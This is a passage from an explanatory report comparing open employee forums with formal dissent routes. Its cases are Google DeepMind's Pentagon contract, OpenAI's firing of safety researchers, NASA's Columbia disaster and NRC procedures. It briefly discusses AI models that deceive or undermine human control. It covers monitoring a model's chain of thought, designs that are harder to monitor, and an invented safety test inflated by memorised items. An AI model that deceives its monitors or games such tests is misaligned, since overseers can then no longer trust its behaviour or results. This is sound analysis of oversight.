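He also used vacation days to draft a 25-page proposal for limits on military contracts. It would bar Google's AI from selecting and attacking targets without appropriate human control over each use of force, and from turning bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. The chief scientist would appoint a review body of seven senior staff, with two seats for Google Cloud, to advise on contracts. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days.

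Under the proposal, specialist reviewers could examine confidential terms and would advise Dean and Pichai in private, but a yearly report would tell all of Google's AI employees when the company had overruled them. Yonatan Zunger's privacy reviewers had no such arrangement when executives met without them to discuss Dragonfly.

At lunch on March 17, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On April 1 Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They did not answer until Turner reminded them. One then sent him to more junior staff, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. Turner asked the two senior staff to decide whether Hassabis should look at the proposal again, and got no reply.

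In late April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified AI contracts. Within days the press reported that Google had signed one, which let the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Turner found out from a Signal group, and he says Google never announced the deal internally.

The two sides agreed in the contract that the military "should not" use the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Turner considers the "should not" language worthless because it binds nobody. A Google spokeswoman said the company remained committed to the principle behind it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others agreed to similar contracts.

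### What each route achieved

| Turner's route | Who could see it | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Email about immigration work | Three chief executives | No reply |
| Post in the discussion channel | DeepMind staff | More than 125 supportive reactions |
| Petition to Dean | Dean, and the employees Turner approached | About 250 signatures |
| Memo predicting a deal | Selected senior staff | No sign that it changed their minds |
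| Proposal for a review body | Hassabis and policy staff | A referral, but no assessment that reached Turner |
| Joint letter to Pichai | Pichai and more than 600 signers | Google signed the contract |

Turner got a fast response in the open channel, mostly from people who had no say in the contract. He also sent direct messages to people who did, but they seldom answered. Hassabis replied, which many chief executives would not do for a research scientist with an unsolicited proposal. The matter was urgent, but nobody was required to assess the proposal by a fixed date, so Turner's messages did not test a formal escalation route.

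Google had a formal ethics review, and it may have worked that same February, apparently without needing a petition. The company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes. Google's official reason was a lack of resources.

Reviewers could judge the drone contest because they knew what the product was for. An "any lawful purpose" contract doesn't specify a use, so reviewers have nothing definite to assess, and Google may never find out what the military does with the model. Turner makes this argument about Google's leaders, who say they accept work only when its benefits substantially outweigh its harms. It applies equally to employees on a forum, who can object far more precisely to a drone swarm than to a contract that permits any lawful use.

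The 2026 letter had about an eighth as many signatures as the one against Maven. Laura Nolan, the engineer who quit over Maven, thought that closed mailing lists had made organizing harder, which is plausible. But Google had also dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025, its competitors were signing contracts, and the government had just punished Anthropic for refusing. Even a forum as active as the one in 2018 might not have stopped this contract.

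Turner thought that only a few people, Dean above all, could change Pichai's mind by threatening to leave, and that Google could easily replace 100 ordinary engineers, so he never expected the number of signatures to decide the outcome. He also thought Google could weaken a larger group by offering some members big retention bonuses, after which the rest wouldn't know who was still willing to quit. A forum can't solve this problem, because clicking a heart is far easier than resigning. Turner left, and he knew of one other employee who did so over the deal, a director of Android security.

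Turner objected to the contract mainly on ethical grounds, but he also raised a technical doubt. DeepMind's safety plans discuss monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, for signs of deception. Google's staff can't read that reasoning on an isolated military network. Turner thought that by default the military wouldn't have people trained to do it either, so a deceptive model would be harder to catch. He was guessing about how Google would install the system. An engineer on the project could quickly confirm or correct him, but probably not in an open channel, because the work is classified.

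### Trust and governance

Hassabis preferred to deal with such questions through relationships instead of fixed rules. He had once tried to negotiate a separate legal structure for DeepMind, but Pichai refused. In a passage Turner quotes from *The Infinity Machine*, a book about the lab, Hassabis said a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing" in a crisis, and that principles written years ahead would set the wrong limits. He decided to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up.

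Turner answers that the person at the table faces the same crisis as the board would, but with less transparency and worse incentives, including company shares and friendships with colleagues. Hassabis's seat at the table should have produced results by now, yet the contract contained no binding limits. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who was still at DeepMind when Turner wrote, independently reached the same conclusion in his essay *Trust is not Governance*. As the title suggests, confidence in the people in charge can't replace arrangements that hold them to their commitments.

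Hassabis may have prevented worse terms without outsiders knowing. But that supports his critics, because employees cannot tell whether a safeguard works if nobody can inspect it. His point about rigid principles is stronger. Turner himself proposed that reviewers judge human control case by case, so he and Hassabis disagree less about flexible rules than about who should be able to check how leaders use them.

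An open forum depends on trust, because employees can argue with a leader there but can't see what the leader says in closed meetings. They can, however, compare the leader's public statements. Hassabis told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", although he had co-written the February 2025 announcement that removed the bans on weapons and surveillance. He said the world had become more dangerous and the basic test had always been whether benefits outweighed harms. On his last day, Turner posted about the contradiction in the discussion channel, and many colleagues replied that they were disappointed.

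Fortune (2026) reported in August that Hassabis's move from chief executive to chairman had left staff unsure how much influence he would keep. An employee who had relied on personal trust in him now had to work out whether his successors would honour that trust.

### The union and the chat channels

DeepMind employees in London had begun organizing a union when Google dropped its ban on weapons work. In May 2026, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition. That figure covers only people who had already joined the union. DeepMind declined to voluntarily recognize the union and its partner, Unite, but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The Communication Workers Union called this a historic first in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union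 Recognition Talks* (2026).

At the first meeting, on July 1, a DeepMind employee read out a letter from pro-union colleagues, and human resources staff interrupted twice, several sources told WIRED. In the letter, the colleagues accused Google of closing or reconfiguring internal chat venues and of preventing staff from replying to company-wide messages about the union. They said that human resources had "reprimanded" employees who tried to get around the restrictions. Khalili (2026), in *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start*, quoted one of the letter's drafters as saying that "the intention was to intimidate".

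DeepMind spokesperson Al Verney told WIRED that the company would have "open dialogue with employees" in the recognition process and that it offered them various other channels for other subjects. In the remarks WIRED published, he neither confirmed nor denied the specific restrictions.

The accusations are hard to assess because Khalili's report doesn't name the channels or give the number of reprimands. "Reconfiguring" a channel could mean anything from adding a moderator to stopping most people from posting. Many companies also block replies to announcements to avoid filling everyone's inbox. But a union campaign is a poor time to block replies, because if management sends everyone its view and employees can answer only in a smaller channel, most readers will see only one side of the argument.

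Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, described more direct moderation. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then posted links to news articles in internal channels. By her account, someone deleted posts containing the word "genocide" under a policy against "aggressive language" (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). A rule against aggressive language ought to concern how employees treat each other, but Google apparently applied it to the words of a news report. Colleagues may well have found the links upsetting or repetitive.

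On November 12, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body for such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind said it had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union and had acted in good faith.

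By December 1 employees expected a vote soon, according to the newsletter article *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), which gave no date for the vote. Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the union, wrote that it would represent 1,200 employees, compared with about 1,000 in the WIRED report that Bot Mutiny summarized.

The organizers want employees to be able to refuse work on projects for ethical reasons, such as technology that automates killing. By Steinhorn's account, DeepMind argues that a union could negotiate only over matters like hours and holiday pay. This disagreement probably matters more than the ballot to employees with doubts about a product. If DeepMind is right, the union could make managers negotiate over those matters, but employees who object to a contract would still have only the chat channels and direct messages to executives, who can choose whether to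 answer.

### A lifetime ban on criticism

Liguori stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon contract broke, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on October 20. She sent colleagues a farewell letter urging them to "stay human", according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She also published her employment agreement, which contained a non-disparagement clause that barred her from criticizing the company, with no end date.

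She was one of two DeepMind researchers who resigned that month over military work, and their departures led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Employees set up an internal group to discuss the clause. Dozens took part, and some compared the clause to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Washington Post reported on the group in early November, and *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarized the Post's story.

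Google told the Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, and that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". It had started leaving the clause out of new contracts but had not changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. One employee concluded that the clause's purpose must be "to basically intimidate people" if Google could not enforce it.

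That conclusion may be unfair to whoever wrote the contracts, since companies often copy old clauses without much thought. But a clause can intimidate people even if nobody meant it to. Suppose a former engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that Google would sue her over a critical article, and that defending herself would cost £500,000. Writing the article would have an expected cost of £5,000 and earn her nothing. The clause would probably deter her without Google ever having to enforce it.

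In the first week of November, a Google executive told UK staff directly that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticized it after leaving, Breese reported. This assurance reduces the risk considerably, but future executives could reverse it much more easily than they could an amended contract. By December, according to Steinhorn, the company was looking into amending the old contracts as well.

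The clause mainly affects what former employees tell the public, but it also affects internal discussion, because executives have less reason to answer a warning on a company channel if the person who wrote it can't later repeat it publicly. Liguori's resignation, the discussion group and the press coverage came within about two weeks of each other, so nobody can say which of them persuaded Google. The group helped employees discover that they had all signed the same promise, which each might otherwise have thought was particular to their own contract.

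### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

OpenAI's dispute centred on information that employees handled or shared, not on a forum post. At the start of October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on October 8, and OpenAI replied publicly the next day.

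OpenAI said in a statement that a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*). It called this a breach of trust. It also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose what any of the three had done.

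The researchers gave a separate explanation for each dismissal.

| Researcher | What the dispute concerned, by the researchers' account | Their defence |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules |
| Wang | Opening an executive's sensitive email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |
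| Balesni | Work with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable | Senior people knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a serious security failure involving OpenAI's AI agents that summer. He said that OpenAI gave him its reason for firing him only verbally and that a security guard then walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

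Korbak and colleagues also denied giving The Information material for an article about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They argued the leak had hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. They had heard rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but said OpenAI never raised it with them. Balesni believed OpenAI had really fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

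Both versions could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule in good faith even if it explained it poorly. Wang's case is the easiest to check, because her request to IT and her report to the executive should both have left dated records. Korbak's case depends on what the policy on talking to METR was at the time and whether he knew it. OpenAI may have good legal or privacy reasons to say little about former employees, but their colleagues then have to guess which conduct was the problem.

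In the same autumn as the firings, other employees resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic because they thought the companies were handling AI irresponsibly, The A.V. Club noted. Biddle contrasted researchers who had quit over a possible future catastrophe with Liguori, who objected to military work that was already under way.

### How to tell whether employees have gone quiet

The three researchers wrote that the firings, and the way OpenAI communicated about them, had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Lawyers and journalists call this a chilling effect, in which people stop saying things they are still allowed to say because they have seen what happened to someone else. Wang said on social media that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

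Engineers at OpenAI could become more careful, like the colleagues in Morrison and Milliken's example of the missed promotion, even if the company fired all three people for good reasons. Vague explanations make this worse. If OpenAI had told staff exactly which rule each person broke, an engineer with a doubt about a safety test could see that posting it was different from what the three had done.

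The evidence for a chilling effect is weak so far. The three had already left when they described their colleagues' fear, so they presumably relied on what friends told them, and frightened employees are the most likely to get in touch. Forlini reported that the firings were causing debate inside OpenAI, which suggests that at least some employees were still willing to argue. But employees who argue openly about a widely known dismissal may still decide not to post a doubt that could be traced to them alone.

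OpenAI could look for the effect in its own Slack records. It could count messages that question a test, a model or a decision, and compare the safety teams with product engineers, whose work has less to do with outside evaluators.

| Invented monthly count of critical posts | Before the firings | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | 200 | 120 | −40% |
| Product engineers | 500 | 450 | −10% |

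The safety teams' posts fell by 30 percentage points more than the product engineers' did. Part of that gap may exist because the three researchers no longer post. If they wrote 20 of the original 200 messages, their colleagues' posts fell by a third, from 180 to 120, and the gap shrinks to about 23 points. The comparison could also understate the effect of the firings, which may have made product engineers more cautious too. It could overstate the effect if the safety teams had less to criticize once the Hugging Face investigation was over. A count like this would have to be anonymous, since employees who learned that the company was searching Slack for critics would have a new reason to keep quiet.

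It would help to know whether employees who stopped posting their doubts raised them elsewhere. If posts fell while anonymous reports or private messages to managers rose, employees would still be raising concerns, but fewer colleagues could check them. If every channel became quieter at once, fear would be a more likely explanation, though a month when employees had few concerns would look much the same.

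Petitions are a rougher measure, but outsiders can follow them. Before the firings, 394 employees signed Pacing the Frontier, the petition that popularized Wang's term "pacing". If a similar petition in 2027 drew only 100 names, that would be some evidence that employees had become more cautious, although the new wording might be less popular or many of the original signers might have left.

The most direct method is an anonymous survey asking whether employees would post a doubt about a model where the whole company could see it. OpenAI would need answers from before October for comparison, because employees asked now how safe they felt in September will remember that month differently after watching three colleagues lose their jobs.

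## Open forums and formal escalation compared for technical risk

A company can use a survey to learn whether its engineers would post their doubts, but not whether anyone would act on them. AI companies are too young to have much of a record of how they responded to warnings. Spaceflight and nuclear power have accident reports and case files that show what happened after particular warnings, and organizations in both fields have created formal escalation routes for engineers who disagree with a decision.

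### The pictures of Columbia's wing

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers reviewing the launch film noticed the strike the next morning. They had never seen one so large, and they emailed a video clip to hundreds of people, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The email made the strike about as visible inside NASA as a post on an open forum would have.

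The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers, tried to estimate the damage. One of them used Crater, a program that engineers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as much. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the wing's heat-resistant tiles. The engineers knew that Crater usually overestimated damage, so they judged that the foam had probably not broken through. But they still wanted photographs of the wing, which the military might be able to take from the ground or from a satellite.

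NASA managers received three separate requests for pictures:

- On January 17 Bob Page, who chaired the film review group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager.
- On January 21 Bob White, a manager at a contractor, phoned another shuttle manager, Lambert Austin, because his employees on the team were worried.
- The same day Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, emailed his own manager in the engineering department and asked whether NASA could "beg" for outside help.

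Hale and Austin both contacted the military, which began looking for a way to take the pictures. On the morning of January 22, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. They all said no, and NASA cancelled its request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team. Its members took the cancellation as a final answer to Rocha's email, although it was partly a response to the other requests.

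A manager had told the team that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked the engineers what this meant, most shrugged. The engineers needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but first had to show that it was bad enough to justify the pictures. The Board pointed out that they had to prove that the flight was unsafe, when NASA usually expected engineers to prove that a flight was safe.

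Later that day Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He cited the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to request pictures through her own department. Rocha declined because he thought managers would refuse without definitive data. Conte passed on his concern anyway, and a flight director replied that he considered it "a dead issue".

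The engineers seem to have kept quiet both because they were afraid and because they thought speaking up was futile. Rocha expected another refusal, and members of the team told the Board that people who raised contrary views risked ridicule from their peers and managers.

On January 24 so many engineers came to hear the team's results that some had to stand in the hallway. An hour later the Mission Management Team heard a short spoken summary, without the charts. Ham asked whether the damage would only mean replacing some tiles after landing, and the manager giving the summary agreed. The official minutes left out the discussion.

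The Columbia engineers concluded that their analysis showed no danger to the flight, and Rocha accepted the last part of that analysis on January 26, so it would be wrong to say that managers ignored engineers who knew the shuttle was doomed. The engineers doubted whether they could trust the analysis without pictures. A manager who wants a yes or no can easily pass on the conclusion and leave out the doubt, as may also have happened with the reviewers' verdict on Bard.

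Some engineers elsewhere kept working on the problem. Bob Daugherty, a landing gear specialist at another NASA centre, heard about the strike from a colleague and arranged simulations of a landing with two flat tyres. He sent his favourable results to a wide group, but shared the worst case only with his managers and a few engineers. NASA later said that some of that week's emails were equivocal and had confused their recipients.

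Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts, because hot gas had entered the wing through a hole in its front edge. The Board asked NASA whether it could have saved them. NASA answered that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have reached the crew if managers had been certain of the damage before January 22. Atlantis would have had to launch between February 10 and 15, before Columbia ran out of the canisters that cleaned its air. Page had first asked for pictures on January 17. NASA cancelled the request for them on January 22, and even approving it that morning might have been slightly too late.

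If 50 engineers had publicly supported Rocha's request on an open forum, Ham would have known who wanted the pictures, and the team might have learned that nobody had properly considered its request. The contractor's most experienced Crater analysts, whom nobody consulted, might also have seen the thread. But nobody on a forum could have ordered the pictures. The engineers also needed someone who had that authority and was required to consider their request and explain any refusal.

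### NASA's dissent process

After the accident, NASA set up a procedure for disagreements like this one, called "Dissenting Opinion" until 2020 and "Formal Dissent" since then. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone thinks is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher managers to review promptly.

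Under NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an engineer who disagrees with a decision first has to tell the person making it. If the disagreement remains, the engineer can declare a formal dissent. When appropriate, the two sides then write a memo together, and a representative of each view approves it before it goes to the next level of management. The dispute can go as high as NASA's Administrator, the head of the agency.

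A joint memo makes it harder for a manager to reduce an objection to one sentence in a meeting. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* adds that preparing the memo helps the next manager decide efficiently.

NASA also gave engineers a second line of authority. Senior specialists in engineering, safety and health, called Technical Authorities, get their authority from the Administrator, independently of project managers. If a Technical Authority and a project manager disagree, the dispute goes up both lines of authority, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. A project manager therefore can't end a safety dispute just by outranking the engineer.

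Under this procedure, Rocha could have gone over his managers' heads without breaking custom. But he would still have had to declare the dissent himself, and someone who worries about ridicule may find a "Formal Dissent" more daunting than an email. The joint memo could also take several days, and the engineers had almost no time left when Rocha asked for pictures.

### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

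The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has let its staff formally challenge its decisions for more than 25 years. One of its two main procedures, called non-concurrence, lets staff who review a draft refuse to agree to it. For example, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* reports that ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed one draft inspection report, so any of them could have objected before the NRC published it.

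Once the agency has settled on a position, any employee or contractor can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). It can concern a technical, legal or policy question, as the NRC explains on a poster for its staff. A case goes through these steps:

1. The employee discusses the disagreement informally with a supervisor, which should be enough to resolve most cases.
2. If it isn't, the employee files the DPO in writing.
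3. A senior manager appoints a panel to review it.
4. The panel reports its findings and conclusions to a senior manager, who makes a decision.
5. The employee can appeal to a higher official.

One case at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began with a concern about how staff were closing the long-running question of whether debris could block a reactor's emergency cooling after a pipe broke. On November 4, 2008, Leeds appointed three colleagues to examine the concern (Leeds, 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). By July 2009 the case was on appeal, and Leeds was sending his views to Bill Borchardt, then the NRC's most senior staff official. The NRC (2010) released the documents to the public in June 2010, so outsiders can see who reviewed the concern and when, which is rarely possible for a concern raised on a company's Slack.

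But eight months is a long time to wait for an answer about a reactor. A special panel that reviewed the programme for the NRC (2002) wanted a flexible timetable with a maximum of 120 days, but even that can be too slow. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days without it, and the NRC extended this first to 21 days and then to 62. Staff filed DPOs against the extensions (Lochbaum 2017, *NRC's Decision Making*). Even if they had filed on the first day, a 120-day review would have ended about two months after the 62 days were up.

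An objection to the draft approval would have been more useful, since the NRC could have settled it before the reactor continued operating. In its current rules, the NRC (2023) also introduced a rapid resolution process for DPOs, new time targets for each case, and a "Tiger Team" to help with the programme, presumably because people were unhappy with the speed.

Few employees use either procedure. The NRC has a few thousand employees, and the scale on its chart of non-concurrences for 2007 to 2019 stops at 25 a year. The numbers may be low because informal talks settle most disagreements, as the NRC hopes, or because employees don't think a formal objection is worth the trouble.

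It is also unclear how often formal dissent changes anything. *Stifling Dissent*, the watchdog group POGO's comparison of these channels across US government agencies, found few public success stories. Some agencies only make sure that leaders hear about a dissent. Others investigate it and reach a conclusion, and POGO found these mostly where disagreements are technical. This makes sense, because investigators can't prove that a policy is wise the way they can check a calculation.

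A formal procedure doesn't remove the fear of retaliation either. The 2002 panel interviewed people who had filed dissents and recommended steps to reduce this fear. It also proposed that the NRC reward people for filing, which suggests that some didn't feel safe doing so. A panel can keep a case from thousands of colleagues, but the supervisor usually knows who filed it and may have the most influence over that person's career.

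The NRC has repeatedly checked its own procedure. Its inspector general audited the programme in 2000, the special panel reviewed it two years later, and the NRC based its recommendations in a later assessment on the most common staff complaints. The panel could look at old cases and interview the people involved because each case had a file. A company could examine its Slack in a similar way, but it would first have to decide which of millions of messages raised safety concerns and whether anyone had answered them.

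### The two routes side by side

The table compares a typical open forum with a typical formal route for an engineer who doubts a system or a test.

| | Open forum | Formal escalation route |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Any reader may notice or explain a fault | Starts only when someone has a doubt they are willing to file |
| Speed | Replies can come in minutes, but a decision may never come | Days to months, often with a deadline |
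| Expertise | Whoever reads the post, including unexpected experts | Reviewers chosen by a manager |
| Evidence of shared concern | Replies and votes give a rough idea | Hard to see if only one person files |
| Duty to answer | Usually none | A named person must answer |
| Protection of the speaker | Many colleagues see the name | Fewer people know, but the boss may be one of them |
| Confidentiality | Weak | Stronger |
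| Record | Easy to search, but may contain no decision | A file with a decision, which colleagues may not see |

Open forums are better than formal escalation at finding faults but worse at getting a decision. A company can combine the two, as Google already does after a serious failure in one of its services. Engineers write a blameless postmortem that many colleagues can read and comment on, as they can on a forum. The postmortem also has an owner, and the engineers list the repairs, assign each one to a particular person and track whether that person finishes it.

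This works partly because nobody has to prove that a problem exists once a service has gone down. Rocha had difficulty because the damage was still uncertain. A company could use the same kind of document for near misses and disputed tests, and make someone responsible for finding out whether the doubt is correct. Its engineers would then write up far more problems, some of them imaginary, and need more time to deal with them.

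### Risk reports and outside evaluators at AI labs

Anthropic publishes risk reports about the dangers of its AI models. In the October 2024 version of its safety policy, it promised to share summaries of the reports it used at the time with most staff, and fuller versions with a smaller group who might notice something the writers had missed. The chief executive and a designated officer made the final decision. Sharing the reports gave them more readers, as a forum would, but Anthropic promised to seek comments, which is a weaker commitment than answering each one.

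People inside the company still review these reports. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, a draft of an internal review of Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic also showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. An internal review by a few chosen people can be very thorough, but it is closer to the NRC's panel than to an open invitation to comment.

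For an earlier review, METR (2025) relied on written answers, interviews with key employees, and internal documents that Anthropic chose to share. Evaluators who work this way have to know what to ask for. Anthropic went further in October 2026 and brought six METR employees into its offices. According to an article in Ukrainian, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gave them company laptops and internal tools roughly like those of its own risk teams, and encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

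If those tools include ordinary access to Slack, the six can probably read most open channels, including researchers' notebooks. They could then find a doubt that an engineer posted and nobody answered, without the engineer having to report it. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Unanswered posts would be a good place to look for that gap.

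Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of information from its reports, such as customers' data and details of how Anthropic's models work, but it can't veto the reports. METR can publicly say whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators who can publish a warning still can't stop a release.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September, but the programme it announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Four organizations are involved, each with a particular task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Another group, Transluce, will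 spend six weeks on site checking OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Depending on the task, OpenAI's assessors can access model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the responsible staff. The list of access quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) does not include internal chat channels. Apollo can publish information from its talks with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

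There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an employee can be mistaken and a published mistake could do a lot of damage. But the rule is a problem when an employee's doubt concerns something Apollo's team can't check with its access. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues ran a test five times and reported only the best result. If the other four results lie outside the agreed access and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report the refusal but not the allegation. If the engineer had posted the allegation in an open Slack channel, other colleagues would at least have learned about it.

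California's SB 53 also requires the largest AI developers to give employees a way to report catastrophic risks anonymously within the company.

### A doubt two weeks before a launch

In this invented example, an AI company plans to release a model on a Monday. Two weeks before, an engineer who works on training data reviews the main safety test, which checks whether the model refuses dangerous requests. The model refused 392 of the 400 requests, or 98%, above the 95% the company requires. But she finds near copies of 300 of the requests in the training data, so the model may simply have memorized how to respond to them.

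Only the other 100 requests are a fair test. If all eight failures are among them, the model's real score is 92% and it should not pass. If the failures are spread evenly, two are among them, the score is still 98%, and her concern is unfounded. She can't tell which is true because she doesn't have access to the list of failures.

She posts her finding in the company's open safety channel on Slack that morning. If a colleague who has the list sees it, he can settle the question before lunch, faster than any formal procedure would. But the people who wrote the test may not read that channel. Thirty other people react with a worried emoji, and because of the bystander effect, each assumes somebody has told the test's writers. By Thursday, newer messages have pushed the post out of sight. The company releases the model on schedule, and the warning remains in the archive, where an investigator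 could later find it.

**Through a formal route.** She sends a report to the head of safety, who must answer within 30 days. On Wednesday he appoints two reviewers and gives them the confidential list. They could finish that afternoon, but they have other work, and the deadline falls 16 days after the launch. They may also dispute whether the near copies are close enough to matter, without knowing that a colleague in another office studied this question last year. He would have replied to the Slack post, but he never hears about the report.

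A company can combine an open forum with formal escalation by setting a rule for posts that question whether a product is ready for release. If five engineers from at least two teams endorse such a post, or one member of a standing group of expert reviewers does, the company must name an owner within one working day. The owner must post a written answer within five more working days. The company must hold the release until then unless an executive gives written reasons for going ahead.

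She posts on Monday and gets the fifth endorsement on Tuesday. On Wednesday the company names an owner from outside the team that wrote the test. The colleague in the other office explains in the thread how to identify harmful overlap. The owner finds that seven of the eight failures are among the 100 fair requests, which makes the score 93%. He posts the score the following Wednesday without revealing the requests, and the company has five days to postpone the launch.

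A post about a fault that only two people understand won't get five endorsements, so the company has to rely on an expert reviewer noticing it. Sending every such post to the reviewers automatically could reduce the risk that they miss one. An engineer on a secret project may not be allowed to post at all, and needs a cleared reviewer who can publish the conclusion without the details. Someone who is afraid to post needs another person who can post for them.

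A lower threshold also creates more work. Suppose employees post 100 such doubts a month and each answer takes two working days. If ten posts pass the threshold, answering them takes 20 working days, about one person's full-time job. If the company lowers the threshold and 60 pass, it needs six people. Without enough people, owners will probably start writing short, vague answers to meet the deadline.

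Under any threshold, an owner can answer on time without telling the engineer anything useful, for example by writing "We have reviewed this and are comfortable with the test." The company could require owners to state what they checked, what they found and what will change, and let the engineer appeal to someone outside the product team, as NASA's engineers can. The appeal would need a deadline of a day or two, because the written answer arrives only five days before the launch.
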